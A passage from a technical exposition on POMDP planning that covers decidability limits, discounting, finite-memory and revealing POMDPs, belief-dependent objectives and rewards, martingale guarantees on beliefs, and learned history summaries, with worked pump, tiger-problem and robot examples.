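With a fixed number of steps, the backward recursion from the second section always finishes with the exact answer, however slowly. Small errors in $x$ also have a limited effect. Suppose the true value of $x$ is $1/2+\eta$, but the agent assumes it is 1/2. We can simulate the two pumps together so that they differ in any one run with probability $\eta$. Over $T$ runs, they therefore differ in at least one run with probability at most $\eta T$, and the agent can't win with probability above $1/2+\eta T$. If $x$ is 0.500001, the best winning probability over 1,000 runs is at most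 0.501. It jumps to 1 only when the number of runs is unlimited.

Algorithms can also decide some questions about unlimited horizons. Fijalkow points out that we can decide in polynomial time whether two probabilistic automata accept every word with the same probability. For an agent that receives no signals, this means we can check whether two models of the world give every plan the same probability of success, although no algorithm can decide in general whether either model has a good plan.

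An incomplete algorithm can also be useful. The 2015 paper on leaktight automata describes one for the value 1 problem that always stops and is always right when it answers "yes". A "no" is reliable only if the automaton satisfies a condition that excludes certain slow leaks of probability between groups of states. Similarly, a planner that searches ever longer horizons can prove that a POMDP has a plan whose value is above the threshold, and a planner that finds an upper bound below the threshold can prove that no such plan exists. But no planner is guaranteed to find one of these proofs for every POMDP.

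## Restrictions that make the problem decidable

The undecidability proofs rely on runs with no fixed end and an agent that may never find out which state it is in. Some also rely on policies with unlimited memory. Removing any one of these features makes many questions decidable, but every restriction has a drawback.

### Finite horizons and discounting

With a fixed number of steps, the backward recursion gives the exact best value. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) shows that an algorithm can then decide threshold questions for the expected total, CVaR, mean-variance (the mean minus a multiple of the variance) and entropic risk (the certainty equivalent of an exponential utility). However, the agent ignores everything after the last step, so if it plans for 100 runs of a pump, it has no reason to leave the pump in working order.

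Discounting allows an endless run but makes late rewards almost irrelevant. If the discount factor is $\gamma$ and no reward is larger than $R$ in size, everything after the first $N$ steps adds up to at most

$$\sum_{t=N}^{\infty}\gamma^t R=\frac{\gamma^N R}{1-\gamma}.$$

To keep this below an error $\varepsilon$, the agent has to plan for

$$N\ge\frac{\ln\big(R/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))\big)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

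steps. For $\gamma=0.99$, $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is $\ln(10{,}000)/0.01005\approx916.4$, so 917 steps are enough. For $\gamma=0.999$ it takes 11,508. Cutting off the rest changes the total of every possible run by at most $\varepsilon$, and Latha and colleagues show that all four measures then change by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. An algorithm can therefore approximate the best value as closely as we like.

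Exact questions can still be undecidable. Suppose a robot earns 1 when it delivers coffee and nothing otherwise. Its average discounted reward in the worst tenth of runs (a CVaR) is above 0 exactly when it delivers the coffee with probability above 0.9, no matter how late. Latha and colleagues use this equivalence to prove that no algorithm can decide whether the best CVaR of a discounted reward is above 0. They credit Madani, Hanks and Condon with the corresponding result for expected discounted reward, and list discounted mean-variance and discounted entropic risk as open.

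The best value can still be approximated. A program that computes ever closer bounds will eventually place the best value above or below any threshold it doesn't equal. It runs forever only if the two are equal, which happens in the CVaR proof whenever the answer is "no", because the value is then exactly 0. A designer who can accept an error of 0.01 therefore loses little.

Caps need more care, because a tiny change in the total can decide whether a run exceeds its cap. Suppose the cap is 1, the discounted harm after 917 steps is 0.995, and up to 0.01 may follow. The agent can't tell whether the total will exceed the cap. It can instead plan for a cap of 0.99 over the first 917 steps, which is safe but slightly too strict.

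A more serious problem is that a discounted cap can permit unlimited total harm. Discounting suits money, which earns interest, but a leak is no less harmful because it happens later. At $\gamma=0.99$, harm counts for half as much after 69 steps. A pump that is harmless for 459 runs and then leaks one unit in every run forever has a discounted total of 0.99, so it satisfies a cap of 1 even though the real total grows without limit. In terms of the allowance from the section on risk budgets, the agent divides what is left by 0.99 after each step, so an unused allowance of 1 grows to about 101 after 459 steps, which is enough to cover one unit of harm per run indefinitely.

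### Policies with finite memory

For objectives about endless runs, Chatterjee and colleagues restrict the policy instead of the horizon. A policy with finitely many memory states turns the POMDP into a finite Markov chain, whose states are pairs of environment state and memory state. With probability 1, the chain eventually enters a recurrent class, a set of pairs that it never leaves and where it visits every pair infinitely often. A parity objective holds with probability 1 if the lowest priority is even in every recurrent class the chain can reach. This condition depends only on which transitions are possible, so small errors in the probabilities don't matter unless they make a possible transition impossible or an impossible one possible.

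Chatterjee and colleagues also limit how much memory the agent needs. Starting from any successful finite-memory policy, they merge memory states that lead to the same kinds of recurrent class. In a merged state, the new policy chooses at random among all the actions that the original states would have chosen. The hard part of the proof is to show that these extra actions don't spoil the recurrent classes. The result is a successful policy with at most

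$$2^{3\,d\,|S|}$$

memory states, where $d$ is the number of priorities. For two environment states and two priorities, the bound is 4,096. For ten environment states, it is about $10^{18}$. Deciding whether such a policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, both for success with probability 1 and for success with any positive probability, so exponential time is enough and unavoidable in the worst case.

The restriction excludes policies that have to count without limit, such as the one that ran a pump in ever longer batches. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter in practice, because any controller we can build has finite memory.

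Threshold questions have no general memory bound like the one above, and they stay undecidable because the plans in those undecidability proofs are already finite. If we fix the amount of memory in advance, the question becomes decidable for deterministic policies, because there are finitely many of them and we can evaluate each by solving linear equations. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that, under discounted or average rewards, the problem is NP-complete for stationary policies, which react only to the latest signal. But a policy with slightly more memory might do much better, and no algorithm can compute in general how much memory is enough to pass a threshold.

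### Planning on belief supports

An agent can also plan on its belief support, the set of states that are still possible. If this set is $b$, then after action $a$ and signal $o$ the new set is

$$b'=\{\,s' : \text{some } s\in b \text{ can move to } s' \text{ under } a \text{ and produce } o\,\}.$$

The states of the belief-support MDP are these sets. The exact transition probabilities between sets don't affect whether an agent can satisfy a parity objective with probability 1, so Belly and colleagues make all possible next sets equally likely.

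To plan for a parity objective, we also need a priority for each set. Belly and colleagues require the highest priority that recurs forever to be even, whereas Chatterjee and colleagues require the lowest to be even. The two-state counterexample from the previous section shows that the two obvious rules, giving a set the highest or the lowest priority of any state in it, can both fail.

In the pump version, the pump starts out working, has a fixed chance of breaking permanently on each run, and gives no signals. The belief support is {working, broken} after every run, but the pump eventually breaks with probability 1, so only the priority of "broken" should matter.

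| Priority of "working" | Priority of "broken" | Correct answer | Highest-priority rule | Lowest-priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | No | **Yes** | No |
| 3 | 2 | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | No | No | **Yes** |
| 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes | **No** |

The answers in bold are wrong. Each rule can approve an objective that the agent can't satisfy and reject one that it can.

Relabelling the sets isn't always enough, because the support can also lack the information needed to choose actions. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with six hidden states that all look alike, two actions $a$ and $b$, and an objective of visiting two of the states only finitely often. After the first step, all six states are always possible. An agent that looks only at the support can always take $a$, always take $b$, or choose at random, and in each case it keeps returning to the two states it should stop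 visiting. If it alternates between $a$ and $b$, it eventually stops visiting them, but this requires remembering its last action, which the support doesn't record.

### Revealing POMDPs

Belly and colleagues trace these failures to information loss that accumulates without limit, and they study POMDPs where this cannot happen. A POMDP is weakly revealing if, under every policy, the belief support shrinks to a single state infinitely often with probability 1. It is strongly revealing if every possible move to a state $s'$ can produce a signal that occurs only on moves to $s'$. Strong revelation implies weak revelation. An algorithm can test for strong revelation in polynomial time by checking each transition, while testing for weak revelation is EXPTIME-complete.

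When only one state is possible, the belief gives it probability 1, so the support contains as much information as the belief. The support may then lose information, but only until the state is next known. Suppose the agent chooses its actions from the support alone, and some support keeps recurring. From a known state, there is a fixed minimum chance of reaching that support with any given member as the true state. Every member therefore keeps recurring too, so the highest priority among the members is the right label for the support.

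In the pump example, we can add a light that comes on after 1 percent of runs and shows the pump's true condition. At some point it will show that the pump is broken, and from then on the only possible state is "broken". The highest-priority rule now gives the correct answer in all four rows of the table, and in this example so does the lowest-priority rule.

#### Which objectives become decidable

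Belly and colleagues (AAAI 2025) prove that if a POMDP is weakly revealing and the support MDP has a policy that succeeds with probability 1, the same policy succeeds with probability 1 in the POMDP. The converse holds when the priorities are 0, 1 and 2, which covers both Büchi and coBüchi objectives. For these priorities, deciding whether the agent can succeed with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete.

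With priorities 1, 2 and 3, weak revelation isn't enough and the problem is undecidable. In the paper's example, the agent plays an endless series of rounds, each of which begins in a known state. It can wait during a round, and if $n$ steps pass without a return to the start, it is in a good state with probability $1-2^{-n}$. When it commits, it visits a state with priority 2 if it was in the good state and priority 3 if it wasn't. To succeed, it has to commit infinitely often and be wrong only finitely often. It can do this by waiting for $n$ such steps in round $n$, since the expected number of wrong commitments is then $\frac12+\frac14+\frac18+\dots=1$. But every set in the support MDP has an odd highest priority, so planning on supports gives the wrong answer, "no".

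Strong revelation rules this example out, because a signal would have to be able to reveal the good state. The agent could then wait for that signal and never commit wrongly. For strongly revealing POMDPs, the support MDP gives the right answer for every parity objective, and the problem is EXPTIME-complete. This result doesn't extend to games against an opponent, where even coBüchi objectives remain undecidable.

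The method is also useful for POMDPs that reveal nothing about the state. We can add a small chance that each state is revealed to the agent and solve the modified problem. If the agent can't succeed with probability 1 in the modified problem, it can't in the original either. But success in the modified problem doesn't imply success in the original. For example, an agent that has to name the condition of pump A can wait for the state to be revealed in the modified problem, but it can only guess in the original. Belly and colleagues suggest first solving the problem as if the agent saw every state, which takes polynomial time, and running the slower test only if the first doesn't rule out success.

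#### The tiger problem

Belly and colleagues tested their algorithm on a version of the tiger problem, a standard example in which an agent has to open one of two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The agent can listen as often as it likes before it chooses. Each time it listens, it gets a hint pointing to the correct side with probability 0.8, a hint pointing to the wrong side with probability 0.15, or a definite answer with probability 0.05. The chance of a definite answer makes the problem strongly revealing.

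To survive with probability 1, the agent has to wait for a definite answer, which takes 20 attempts on average. An agent that used the hints could open a door much sooner. After three hints that agree, the odds are $(0.8/0.15)^3$, or about 150 to 1, in favour of that side. Hints don't change the support, because both sides remain possible after any number of them.

Three standard deep reinforcement learning methods, A2C, DQN and PPO, were trained for comparison with the exact algorithm and also received the belief support as input. The comparison ran 500 simulations of 500 steps and measured the time since the last bad event that no later good event had made up for. None of the three methods matched the exact algorithm, even after moderate tuning of the rewards and settings.

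This is weak evidence against deep reinforcement learning. The plotted agents used default settings and trained for only 10,000 steps, with a reward of 100 for a good event and $-1$ for a bad one. The policy they had to find is also very simple: listen while both sides are possible, then open the safe door. The comparison does show that an exact algorithm can solve a small problem of this kind without tuning.

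### Approximating the best probability

Even when an agent can't succeed with probability 1, it can be useful to know its best chance of success. Asadi and colleagues showed in late 2025 that for strongly revealing POMDPs, an algorithm can approximate in exponential time the best probability of satisfying any parity objective. In general POMDPs, no algorithm can approximate this probability, even when the objective is only to reach a goal.

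In their proof, Asadi and colleagues replace the parity objective with belief-reachability, which requires the agent to reach a target state and know that it is there. The targets are the states from which the agent could satisfy the parity objective with probability 1 if it knew its starting point. Belly and colleagues give a method for finding these states. Asadi and colleagues prove that the best probability of satisfying the original objective equals the best probability of knowingly reaching a target.

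With probability 1, every run eventually settles into a group of states and actions that it keeps repeating. If that group satisfies the objective, an agent that knows it is in one of the group's states can stay in the group forever and keep visiting all of it, using later announcements to guide its actions. Every state in such a group is therefore a target, and the agent will eventually learn that it is in one.

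Belief-reachability is easier to approximate because the agent doesn't need an unlimited horizon. Call an action reliable if it doesn't lower the best achievable probability. If the agent chooses at random among its reliable actions, then within $n=|S|+2$ steps it will know that it is in a target, or in a state from which no target is reachable, with probability at least

$$q=\delta_{\min}^2\left(\frac{\delta_{\min}}{|A|}\right)^{|S|},$$

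where $\delta_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability in the model. The chance that the matter is still open after $k$ blocks of $n$ steps is at most $(1-q)^k$, so a horizon of

$$T=n\left\lceil\frac{\log\varepsilon}{\log(1-q)}\right\rceil$$

steps is enough for an error of $\varepsilon$. The algorithm then runs the backward recursion on a grid of beliefs, rounding each new belief to a nearby grid point. The grid is fine enough that each step adds at most $\varepsilon/(T+1)$ to the error.

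These bounds are far from practical. The tiger problem has four states (two positions of the tiger, plus death and victory), three actions and a smallest probability of 0.05. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formula gives a horizon of about 143 billion steps, but listening 90 times is enough to get a definite answer with probability above 0.99.

The theorem also removes the gap between success with probability 1 and success with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Asadi and colleagues illustrate the gap with an agent that waits for a hidden change and then has to commit. The change happens with probability 1/2 at each step, committing too early is fatal, and after each success the agent has to start again. Without signals, the agent can make its total risk as small as it likes by waiting longer each round, but never zero. If signals occasionally reveal the state, it can wait until it knows the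 change has happened. Strongly revealing POMDPs always have an optimal policy, so an agent that can get arbitrarily close to probability 1 can also reach it.

### Does revelation extend to the tracker?

The definitions of revelation concern the hidden state, but if the objective depends on a hidden tracker, the condition must hold for the pair of state and tracker.

Suppose a pump's condition is redrawn at random as soon as each run ends, with an equal chance of faulty and sound. A light shows the new condition one time in ten. The POMDP over the pump's condition is strongly revealing. But if the light stays off before a run, the agent doesn't know whether that run leaked, and it can't find out by observing the pump's condition later. After 100 runs, about 90 of them without the light, the agent's estimate of the total leakage has a standard deviation of about 4.7 units.

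The pair isn't even weakly revealing. If the agent runs the pump once without the light and then stops, the total could be 0 or 1, and the agent will never find out which. With a cap on total harm, an agent that keeps running the pump will eventually see enough faults to be certain that the total has exceeded the cap, but by then it is too late to stay under it.

A harm gauge would make the problem decidable if, after every run, the agent had some chance of reading both the gauge and the pump's condition at once. The tracker must also have finitely many values, because the theorems cover only finite POMDPs. With a cap of 3, it can use the totals 0 to 3 and a single value for everything above 3. Two conditions and five totals give 10 pairs, so there are at most $2^{10}-1=1{,}023$ supports.

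Belly and colleagues conjecture that revelation is common in practice, for example in systems with occasional visible resets. Such a reset can reveal progress on a repeating task. When a robot delivers the coffee and receives its reward, it knows that its reward machine is back at the start. A reset doesn't erase or reveal past harm, though. Replacing a pump gives the agent a pump in a known condition, but it doesn't undo the earlier leaks or show how large they were.

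#### States that stay known

Another restriction does extend from the state to the tracker. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) calls a POMDP posterior-deterministic if the current state, action and signal together determine the next state. The agent may never learn the state, but once it does, it knows the state from then on. The tiger problem belongs to this class if the game ends when a door opens. The class also includes problems in which the agent sees its surroundings but doesn't know which of several fixed models describes them, as when a doctor is unsure which model of a disease is correct.

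For this class, an algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal as closely as we like. The number of states the agent might be in never grows, because each state has at most one successor for a given action and signal. If the agent stays among the same supports for long enough, either it can learn to distinguish some of the states with any desired confidence, or it can reach only finitely many beliefs there. The algorithm builds a tree of beliefs and computes converging lower and upper bounds on the best probability.

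A tracker fits into this class without further conditions. Its next value depends only on its current value, the state, the action and the next state, so a signal that determines the next state also determines the next pair of state and tracker value. Pumps A and B qualify, with or without an alarm, because their conditions stay the same or change on a fixed schedule. We can therefore approximate the best probability of finishing a job within a cap on whole units of harm, even if the job has no time limit. A pump whose condition changes at random doesn't qualify unless a signal always reveals the change.

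These restrictions are unnecessary if the agent only has to stay under the cap, but they matter when it also has to finish something. Fijalkow and colleagues report that the best probability of avoiding a set of states forever can be approximated in every POMDP. When harm is counted in whole units, the pairs above the cap form such a set.

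## Objectives stated over beliefs instead of hidden facts

The objectives so far have referred to facts that the agent may never learn, such as the total harm or the state of a reward machine. A designer can instead state an objective over the agent's belief, which the agent can compute. "Finish the task" becomes "be 95 percent sure that the task is done", and "never run a faulty pump" becomes "never let the probability of a fault exceed 10 percent". The agent always knows whether such a condition holds. If the objective also depends on the past, for example on whether the probability of a fault has ever exceeded 10 percent, the agent can work that out from its history.

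The belief still has to cover everything the condition mentions. To be 95 percent sure that a task is done, the agent needs a joint belief over the environment and the reward machine. Planning also remains undecidable in general, because the emptiness problem is itself a question about a belief objective. (The belief-reachability that Asadi and colleagues can approximate in strongly revealing POMDPs is the special case where the agent must be certain.)

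### Rewards for being certain

In an ordinary POMDP, the reward for a belief is the average of the rewards for the hidden states, so it is a linear function of the belief. Such a reward can't give the agent extra credit for knowing whether a pump is faulty. If the reward is 1 when the agent is certain of a fault and 1 when the agent is certain that the pump is sound, it is also 1 when the agent is unsure.

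Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, remove this limitation. Their ρ-POMDP keeps the states, signals and belief update of a POMDP but allows any reward $\rho(b,a)$. Their main example is negative entropy, shifted so that total ignorance earns 0:

$$\rho(b)=\log_2|S|+\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s).$$

For a pump, this is 0 at a belief of 0.5, about 0.28 at 0.8 or 0.2, and 1 at certainty.

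They consider the objection that information is only ever a means to an end, so a well-posed problem should reward the end. A doctor's tests, for instance, matter because they lead to a correct diagnosis, which an ordinary POMDP can reward. They reply that designers sometimes separate finding information from using it, as in surveillance, where nobody knows in advance what the agent will find or what to do about it.

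Araya-López and colleagues prove that if $\rho$ is convex, the value function is convex too. Existing algorithms can then handle the new rewards, because they already store value functions as lists of planes, and a set of tangent planes approximates a convex reward from below. The approximation error tends to 0 as the tangent points get denser, even for entropy, whose slope is infinite at certainty. However, with ten tangent planes, an exact backward step can produce ten times as many planes as in an ordinary POMDP.

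The 2010 paper reports no experiments. In *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021) built a planner that handles any belief-dependent reward by simulating many possible futures. The planner must simulate several states along each branch of its search tree, because it can't estimate from a single state how uncertain the agent would be. In their experiments it outperformed myopic methods, so planning several observations ahead improved the results.

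### Temporal logic over beliefs

An order of events, such as "search until you are sure, then return to base", is awkward to express as a reward. *Distribution Temporal Logic* (Jones, Schwager and Belta, 2013) extends temporal logic for this purpose. Its formulas can contain conditions on the hidden state and on the belief, joined by operators such as "until" ($\mathcal U$) and "eventually".

In their example, a robot searches two rooms for survivors after a disaster. Its task has the form $\phi_1\,\mathcal U\,\phi_2$. The first part says that if the robot is sufficiently confident that its room is unsafe and contains a survivor, it must carry the survivor to the other room. It does this until

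$$\phi_2=\bigwedge_{i=1,2}\big[H(b_i^{\text{safety}})<0.375\big]\wedge\big[H(b_i^{\text{survivor}})<0.375\big]\wedge\big[\text{room } i\text{ is safe or empty}\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the robot's belief about one yes-or-no question. An entropy of 0.375 bits means that the robot is about 93 percent sure of the answer. The last bracket concerns the hidden state, so the robot can't check it directly. Jones and colleagues compute the probability that a finished run satisfied the formula by adding up the probabilities of all the hidden histories that fit the record and satisfy it. They don't compute policies.

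They compared two handwritten policies in 250 simulated trials each. A robot that changed rooms on a fixed schedule left all survivors safe in 86 percent of trials, and its average computed probability of satisfying the formula was 0.855. A robot that changed rooms when its entropy was low enough did better, with 91.6 percent and 0.992. The success rate and the probability measure slightly different events, because the formula can be satisfied before the last step, while the success rate counts where the survivors are at the end. So the gap between 91.6 percent and 0.992, which would be too large for chance if both measured the same event, doesn't show whether the robot's probabilities were accurate.

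#### The Gaussian version

Vasile, Leahy and colleagues (2016), in *Control in Belief Space with Temporal Logic Specifications*, do compute policies, for beliefs that are normal distributions with mean $\hat x$ and covariance $P$. All the conditions in their logic concern the belief. A wheeled robot had to travel between two regions forever, avoid an obstacle and satisfy

$$\square\big(\mathrm{tr}(P)\le0.9\big)\;\wedge\;\square\big(\text{in a corridor}\Rightarrow\mathrm{tr}(P)\le0.6\big).$$

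Here $\square$ means "always" and $\mathrm{tr}(P)$ is the sum of the variances. To avoid planning over a continuum of beliefs, the method picks sample points and uses local controllers that bring the belief close to a known distribution around each point. In the experiment, 23 such points and an automaton for the task gave an MDP with 144 states.

The physical robot met the specification in all 24 of its circuits. Assuming independent circuits, the failure rate could still be as high as about 12 percent per circuit, at 95 percent confidence. "Avoid the obstacle" requires only that the robot's estimated position stay outside the obstacle. The variance limits keep the true position close to the estimate if the noise model is right. A June 2026 survey, *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, still includes this logic among the approaches to noisy perception.

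### Limits on future beliefs

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, put the condition on the beliefs that the agent might hold in the future:

$$\Pr\big(\phi(b_\ell)\ge\delta\text{ for every }\ell=k,\dots,k+L\;\big|\;b_k,\pi\big)\ge1-\epsilon.$$

The function $\phi(b)$ can be the probability that the robot is in a safe place, or another property of the belief such as a CVaR. $\delta$ is the minimum value of $\phi(b)$ required at each belief, and $\epsilon$ is the share of futures in which the agent may miss it. In another form of the constraint, a total over the run has to reach $\delta$. An explorer could use that form to stop once it can't expect to learn enough.

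Unlike the belief constraint, an ordinary chance constraint averages over signals. Suppose an action leads to one of three equally likely signals, after which the probability of being safe is 0.1, 1 or 1. The average is 0.7, so the action satisfies a chance constraint with a threshold of 0.7. It violates the belief constraint with $\epsilon=0$ because the probability after the first signal is below $\delta$. A planner using this constraint can therefore save time by discarding an action as soon as one simulated belief falls below $\delta$.

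In a navigation task with an obstacle, their planner collided in 2 of 50 trials when looking one step ahead with $\delta=0.9$, compared with 19 of 50 for a chance-constrained planner. It also planned about a quarter faster but made slower progress towards the goal. The large advantage in collisions disappeared when both planners looked two steps ahead. At $\delta=0.9$, their planner had 5 collisions and the chance-constrained planner had 7, while at $\delta=0.8$ the counts were 7 and 5.

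If we remove the sensor from the example with three signals, the agent's belief after the action is 0.7 in every case, so the action satisfies the constraint. The action is just as dangerous as before, but the agent no longer finds out when it has gone wrong.

### What a correct belief guarantees

Let $F$ be a fact that the agent's actions can't change, such as whether pump A is faulty, and let $p_t=\Pr(F\mid h_t)$. By the law of total probability, whatever action $a_t$ the agent takes,

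$$\mathbb E[p_{t+1}\mid h_t]=\sum_o\Pr(o\mid h_t,a_t)\,\Pr(F\mid h_t,a_t,o)=p_t.$$

A process with this property is called a martingale. After a run of pump A from a belief of 0.5, the belief is 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, which averages to 0.5. An agent can choose what to observe and when to stop, but neither choice can raise the belief on average. The belief that a task is done can rise on average, but only because the agent can do the task.

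The martingale property limits how often an agent can become convinced. If it stops looking as soon as its belief reaches $c$, its average final belief still equals the prior $p_0$. The runs that reach $c$ contribute at least $c$ times their probability to that average, so

$$\Pr(p_t\ge c\text{ at some time }t)\le\frac{p_0}{c}.$$

The bound also holds for infinite runs. If a robot starts with a prior of 0.3 that a cell contains gold, it can become 95 percent sure of this in at most 32 percent of cases, however long it studies the cell.

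The agent's claims are also reliable. If it announces $F$ only when $p_t\ge0.95$, at least 95 percent of its announcements are true, because $p_t$ is the true probability of $F$ given everything the agent has seen. This holds even if the agent has an incentive to make the claim and keeps observing until it can. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and the agent runs pump A until it is at least 95 percent sure of a fault, which takes three more alarms than silences. Every faulty pump eventually reaches that lead, but only $(0.2/0.8)^3=1/64$ of sound pumps ever do, so 64 out of 65 claims are true.

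(The guarantee is an average over all the cases that the prior describes. If old pumps are faulty more often than new ones and the agent doesn't know a pump's age, its claims that a pump is sound will be less reliable for old pumps.)

### When a belief limit forbids looking

Suppose that pump A now has a prior fault probability of 0.08, and the agent must never let the probability of a fault exceed 0.10. Before the first of ten runs, it can test the pump. The test is as reliable as the alarm. It sounds with probability

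$$0.8\times0.08+0.2\times0.92=0.248,$$

and the belief in a fault then rises to $0.064/0.248\approx0.26$. After silence, the belief falls to about 0.02.

The limit rules out testing, because an agent that tests has a 24.8 percent chance of breaking the limit, even if it responds to the alarm by shutting the pump down permanently. An agent that never tests stays at 0.08 and always satisfies the limit.

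| | Run without testing | Test, and run only after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of running a faulty pump | 0.08 | 0.016 |
| Expected harm | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Expected number of runs | 10 | 7.52 |
| Probability that the belief exceeds 0.10 | 0 | 0.248 |

The test reduces the expected harm by four fifths, but the objective counts only the belief.

A planner may miss the conflict if its predictions leave out unexpected measurements. For example, *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) assumes that future measurements equal their predicted values, so the belief evolves predictably. A pump controller that planned this way wouldn't predict the alarm that breaks its limit. Other methods, such as the one in *Intention-Aware Control Based on Belief-Space Specifications and Stochastic Expansion* (2024), use beliefs without any observations.

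Objectives that require confidence distort the choice of tests in a different way. Suppose the agent is 90 percent sure that a task is done and earns a reward if its final belief is at least 0.95. With a perfect test, it earns the reward with probability 0.9. A worse test passes every finished task and 47 percent of unfinished ones. A pass on this test raises the agent's belief to 0.95, and the probability of a pass is about 0.947, so the agent prefers the worse test. Its claims that the task is done are still right 95 percent of the time, but it rejects a test that would have found every unfinished task.

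Not every belief objective has this effect. If the reward is a convex function of the belief, Jensen's inequality implies that a free observation never lowers its expected value. Negative entropy is convex, unlike a penalty that starts abruptly at 0.10. In the Gaussian case, a limit on the variance also encourages measurement, which can only reduce the variance. A designer can also reward uncertainty. *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions* (2026) gives the distance from a uniform belief as a reward for reducing uncertainty, and the negative of that distance as a reward for preserving it.

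### Repairs

The most direct fix is to constrain the hidden fact. If the probability of running a faulty pump must be at most 0.05, the agent has to test, because the probability is 0.08 without the test and 0.016 with it. Execution risk is a constraint of this kind. A free test never makes such an objective harder to meet, because the agent can ignore the result. However, the limit must apply only once, at the start. If it applied again after every signal, an alarm could push the probability above it.

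Alternatively, the designer can reward the agent for gaining information. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) argues that rewards on beliefs suit information gathering better than rewards on states, which address uncertainty only indirectly. The size of the reward is hard to choose. An alarm roughly doubles the entropy of the agent's belief, from 0.40 to 0.82 bits, but silence lowers it to 0.15, so the test reduces entropy by 0.086 bits on average. If the agent receives a reward of 1 per run and has to shut down after an alarm, it loses 2.48 runs on average by testing. The designer would have to add a reward of about 29 per bit to make up for this, and the agent might then spend its time testing things that don't matter. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) describes the choice among the common information rewards as heuristic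 and specific to each environment. No reward helps if a hard limit on the belief still applies, since the test would still break it.

A third option is to require the check. The rule could require the agent to test the pump before the first run and allow runs only while the probability of a fault is at most 0.10. An alarm would then stop the pump without breaking any rule. Both parts of the rule are necessary. If the test were optional, an agent rewarded for each run would skip it and make all ten runs. The rule must also specify how reliable the test has to be, or the agent could comply by using a broken sensor.

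### Optimising against a wrong belief

The guarantees all assume that the computed belief is the true conditional probability. If it isn't, the agent may be able to raise the belief on average just by making observations, and optimisation then favours the actions that raise it most.

Suppose the agent's reward is its final belief that pump A is sound. The belief starts at 0.5, and the agent can choose between two sensors. One works as the agent assumes. The other has failed and is always silent, but the agent treats its silence as evidence that the pump is sound. With the working sensor, the final belief averages 0.5 after any number of readings. With the failed sensor, it is 0.985 after three readings in every run, although the pump is faulty in half of the runs.

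Whether the agent exploits this depends on how it chooses its actions. If it plans with its own model, it expects both sensors to leave the belief at 0.5 on average, so it has no reason to prefer the failed one. If it learns from the rewards it receives, it will learn that the failed sensor yields almost twice as much reward. An agent whose belief update doesn't follow Bayes' rule can even plan to deceive itself, because its belief need not be a martingale under its own model. The robot that became surer of having gold by digging repeatedly in the same cell used such an update.

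We can partly test for such errors using the martingale property. Over many runs, the average belief in a fixed fact should stay at the prior, and if the prior is 0.5, at most 53 percent of runs should ever reach a belief of 0.95. The failed sensor violates both conditions, which we can detect without inspecting any pumps.

The test misses some errors. Suppose a sensor takes one reading with the usual reliability and then keeps repeating it, while the agent treats each repeat as a new reading. After three readings, the agent's belief that the pump is sound is 0.985 in half of the runs and 0.015 in the other half. The average is still 0.5, and only 50 percent of runs reach 0.95. But when the agent claims to be at least 95 percent sure that the pump is sound, it is right only 80 percent of the time. To discover this, someone has to open some pumps and compare their condition with the agent's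 claims.

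## Learning memory from the observation history

An agent that has no usable model of the world, or no room to store the joint belief, can use a learned memory instead. The memory summarizes the observable history, and its update rule comes from training data rather than Bayes' rule.

### Windows, recurrent networks and transformers

The simplest memory is a window that holds the last $k$ actions and signals. It can work well for tracking the hidden state. Pump C's condition changes often enough that, if we give the pump an alarm, a window of 20 signals is nearly as good as the whole history. But no window is long enough to track the total harm, since two histories can have the same last 20 signals even though one had hundreds more alarms before them.

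A recurrent neural network keeps a vector $m_t$ and updates it at every step:

$$m_t=f_\theta(m_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t).$$

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$. The exact belief update has the same form, since it also depends only on the old belief, the last action and the new signal, so a large enough network could learn to approximate it. The network could also learn a much smaller summary of the history. Suppose pump E's condition is redrawn before every run, is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and its alarm is as reliable as before. After $n$ runs and $k$ alarms, the expected total harm is $0.8k+0.2(n-k)$, and the two counts also determine the full distribution of the total. A network can therefore keep track of this distribution with two counters, which is not possible with a fixed-length window of recent signals.

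A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, keeps the sequence itself, up to a maximum length. At each step it computes weighted averages over the stored items, with weights that depend on their content. It can reach an early alarm as easily as a recent one until the early alarm drops out of the stored sequence. After that, the transformer has the same limitation as a window. The language-model agents of Lamb and colleagues avoided this problem because the system wrote the remaining budget into the text after every turn.

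Recurrent networks often do well on benchmarks, but Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) point out in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* that neither these networks nor windows of recent observations came with a bound on how much performance the agent loses by using them. The researchers provide a bound by defining what a good memory has to predict.

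### What a summary has to predict

Let $z_t=\sigma(h_t)$ be any summary of the history $h_t$. Subramanian and colleagues call it an information state if, for each action, it gives the same expected reward and the same probabilities for its own next value as the full history does. An agent that plans on $z_t$ can then do as well as one that plans on the full history. The full history and the belief are both information states, but an information state can be much simpler than either.

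In one of their examples, a machine deteriorates unseen, and the agent can run it or pay to inspect it. After an inspection, the agent can repair or replace the machine. The information state is the machine's condition after the last inspection, repair or replacement, together with the time since then. The agent can track this pair without knowing how quickly the machine deteriorates, so an ordinary learning algorithm can find the best policy from experience. If the objective also capped the total cost of running a worn machine, the pair would no longer be enough, because it omits everything that happened before the last inspection.

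A learned summary will satisfy the conditions only roughly. An approximate information state (AIS) comes with a reward predictor $\hat r$ and a predictor $\hat P$ for the next summary, and for every history and action it satisfies

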